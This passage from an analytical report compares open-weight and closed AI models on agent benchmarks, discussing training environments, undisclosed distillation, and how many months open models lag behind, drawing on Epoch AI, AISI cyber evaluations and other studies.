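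| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 91.0 | 58.5 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 90.1 | 51.8 | 48.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 89.1 | 46.2 | 46.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | open-weight | 88.4 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | open-weight | 85.2 | 45.7 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | open-weight, small | 79.4 | 25.7 | 32.7 |
| OpenThinkerAgent-32B | open-data, small | 21.2 | 6.8 | 2.0 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-32B | open-data, small | 5.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

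The best open-weight models are close to the best closed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 2.6 points behind Claude Opus 5 on GDPval and 3.0 behind on Agents' Last Exam, and it beats the older Opus 4.8 on APEX. Pass rates on Agents' Last Exam differ in steps of a little under one point, which implies about 105 tasks. Opus 5 would have completed 28 of them and GLM-5.2 would have completed 26. Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.2, achieved this with a small fraction of Anthropic's computing budget.

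The exception is APEX, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro trails by ten points and fully completes 32.1% of the tasks, against 42.7% for Opus 5. APEX depends on handling workplace tools, where a gap should appear if Lambert is right. The gap is small on GDPval, which also tests office work, but GDPval separates strong models poorly. Even Qwen3.5-27B, which scores less than half as much as Opus 5 on APEX, gets 79.4 on GDPval.

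The results in *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* need some caution because its own team ran the tests, mostly once per task. Other developers also have access to all three benchmarks and can build environments that resemble them. Cloutier and colleagues warn about this. On their own composite of agent benchmarks, the open-weight Kimi K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Fable 5, yet they prefer Fable for their daily work.

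### Open weights without open environments

The large gap in the table is between the companies that publish model weights and the projects that publish their training data. DeepSeek, Z.AI, Moonshot and Alibaba can afford computing, engineers and purchased environments, and they release the finished model. Open-data projects such as OpenThoughts-Agent release everything, usually start from a small model that one of those companies pretrained, and work on a university budget.

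Releasing a model reveals little about how it was trained. Raoof and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's paper on V4 has more than 50 pages on architecture and training but covers the training data in two paragraphs. Z.AI and the Qwen Team describe in some detail how they generate environments, but an outsider cannot train a model on a description. Xiaomi is unusual in having published some of its environments. Outsiders can only guess at the reasons for this secrecy. DeepSeek competes with the other Chinese labs, its contracts with vendors may forbid publication, and a full list of sources might reveal which American models it had used.

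Open-weight developers guard their environments much as closed ones do. An outsider can run DeepSeek-V4-Pro, record its work, including all its reasoning, and have it score a student model's attempts token by token. But outsiders can't repeat its reinforcement learning or tell how much of the model's skill came from that training.

OpenThinkerAgent-32B, the final model of the OpenThoughts-Agent project, scores 21.2 on GDPval against 88.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and it fully completed none of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Several differences besides environments contribute to this gap.

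Another entry in the same comparison suggests that the pretrained model matters most. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a newer Alibaba model, scored 45.5 on GDPval and 11.4 on Agents' Last Exam before any training in agent environments. Both scores were well ahead of those of OpenThinkerAgent, which Raoof and colleagues had built on the older Qwen3. The newer model trailed only on APEX, with 5.0 against 6.8.

Size also matters, but it doesn't explain all of the differences in scores. Qwen3.5-27B has fewer parameters than OpenThinkerAgent but scores almost four times as high on both GDPval and APEX. Alibaba has not disclosed everything that went into Qwen3.5-27B. Its higher scores reflect a better pretrained model, along with an unknown amount of reinforcement learning and purchased or generated data.

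The kind of training task also matters. OpenThinkerAgent learned from software faults, computer help and cryptocurrency questions, in recordings of at most 32,768 tokens. WorkForge recordings involve office files and average 76,485 tokens. The harness, the program around the model, may matter more, since a student model loses much of its gain when the harness changes. Such skills can also be narrow. Nemotron-Terminal-32B, an Nvidia model that learned terminal work from 264,000 examples, averaged 40.9% over the seven benchmarks that Raoof and colleagues used, only 3.9 points below OpenThinkerAgent, but failed the office tests almost completely.

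Undisclosed distillation is harder to allow for, because nobody outside the companies can measure its effect. The American agencies accuse most of the companies behind the leading open-weight models of training on Claude or GPT. If they are right, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is close to Opus 5 partly because of imitation, and the table understates the advantage good environments give the first company to build them.

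The WorkForge experiment gives some idea of how far a latecomer can catch up. After imitating GLM 5.3 in generated workplaces, the team's 35-billion-parameter Qwen model scored four to six points below Qwen3.5-27B, a finished commercial product of similar size, on all three benchmarks. The project could download the new pretrained model and strong open-weight teacher it needed, and it generated the environments itself. Its model is still about 15 to 27 points behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of DeepSeek's undisclosed training.

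### Whether agentic skills lag further behind

If environments were a strong barrier, open-weight models would trail further on long agent tasks than on other work. Researchers usually measure the gap by how long ago the best closed model was as good as today's best open one. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. It counted an open model as level when the difference could be due to chance. When it required a higher score, the lag was six months. AISI did a similar comparison for cyberattack skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results from September and October.

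Cloutier and colleagues instead took the first important closed model of each period and counted the months until an open-weight model matched its composite score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

| Measured by | Kind of work | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
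| Cloutier and colleagues, from 2024 | reasoning | 8.5 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, from 2025 | agent tasks | 4.8 to 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | long simulated attacks | nearly 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | cyber skills combined | 6 to 7 months |

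On these figures, agents were no harder to match than reasoning models, and Cloutier and colleagues find that matching them took less time. One of the longest lags in the table is for furniture assembly, which involves looking at pictures. The study's measure makes the followers look closer than they were. Kimi K2.6, the model that overtook Opus 4.5, was released on 20 April 2026, according to Epoch AI's data. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February and Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

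AISI's results come closest to isolating the effect of task length, because AISI tested the same models on short and long tasks. One of the long tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. In ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse on the long attack, finishing below Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest models even when it was new.

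This is the best sign that the lag is longer on long tasks, by two or three months. AISI treats it as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such simulations. It also cannot tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

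*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, suggests that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that applied to Epoch AI's estimate of four months, the real lag would be closer to eight. Epoch AI also warns that public benchmarks make the followers look too good, and adds that leading labs do not always release their best models, which would widen the true gap further. However, private benchmarks may overstate the gap, because people who keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, which may degrade them.

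Environments probably explain part of the difference between results on public and private tests. A developer that can read a benchmark can build practice tasks like it, and generated environments have made that cheap. It cannot do this with a client's unpublished accounts or with a test that nobody outside AISI has seen. A longer lag on private tests of professional work than on private tests of coding would therefore be good evidence for Lambert's prediction. The published comparisons do not yet separate professional work from coding in this way.
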